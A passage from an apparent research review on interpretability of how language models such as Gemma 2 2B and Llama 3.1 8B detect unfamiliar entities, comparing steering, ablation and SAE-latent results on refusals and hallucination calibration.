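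An informal study posted on a forum tried something similar with transcoders, dictionaries that reproduce what each MLP adds, in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Its author found 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Ablating them reduced a correct prediction by 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for random sets of 535 features. The random sets were about five times as large, so the effect per feature was slightly larger for the 106 features.

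The same author took 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for the invented Michael Batkin and added them to a prompt about Batkin's sport. Basketball became the top prediction. This is weak evidence about recognition, because the features specific to Jordan presumably encode the fact that he played basketball. The study deserves little weight on either point.

### Why do the results disagree?

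Much of the apparent conflict between Ferrando and colleagues and Vicentino comes from their different outcome measures. Steering every question in the same way may raise refusals without improving calibration. Suppose a model declines 30% of questions about unknown entities and 10% about known ones. If steering raises both figures by 40 points, the model declines far more often but is no better at choosing when to decline. Steering also made Gemma 2 2B decline a question about a famous basketball player, so it might well have failed a calibration test in that model too.

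Steering can improve calibration only if something decides when to apply it. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues note that earlier methods need monitoring and intervention while the model runs, and they instead train the benefits of steering into the model's weights. If this training works, it shows that a model can learn to act on a familiarity signal, but not that it did so before training.

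The best direct evidence is for *strength*, because the experiment on natural values changed it while keeping the model, latent and token the same. The choice of tokens also matters. Steering through to the end of the prompt had almost four times the effect of a similarly high activation at the name alone, though the two were tested on different sets of questions.

The dictionary probably also accounts for some of the difference. In the exchange between matched pairs, the difference-of-means direction removed 61% of the natural gap in refusals, while the unknown-entity latent in the same layer removed 7%. So the layer contains a signal that the model's refusals depend on, and this latent captures only a small part of it. The rest could be in other latents or in the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. But the direction came from labelled groups of entities, so it may also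 include differences unrelated to familiarity.

Editing layer 8 to make unknown entities look more like known ones reduced refusals, but then restoring the direction's original value in layer 15 reversed only 9% of that reduction. Most of the effect must have reached the output by other routes, or later layers must have compensated for the restored signal.

Results also differ between *models*. With the same method, a difference-of-means direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave almost the opposite result from Gemma. Copying the direction's value from unknown to known entities transferred 89% of the difference in refusals, but copying it the other way removed only 7%. In terms of the earlier example, Llama resembles a model that declines if either of two signals is on, while Gemma resembles one that requires both. Llama may therefore have backup signals. If it does, the small effect of removing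 this signal is poor evidence that Llama doesn't use it.

Some models appear to have the signal but not use it. In Brzezinka's comparison, the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers about real and invented entities and never declined, although probes could separate the real entities from the invented ones in all three. Gemma-4-12B did decline, but far more often for real people (52 to 64% of the time) than for real cities (3%). This looks more like special caution about biographies than a general response to unfamiliar names.
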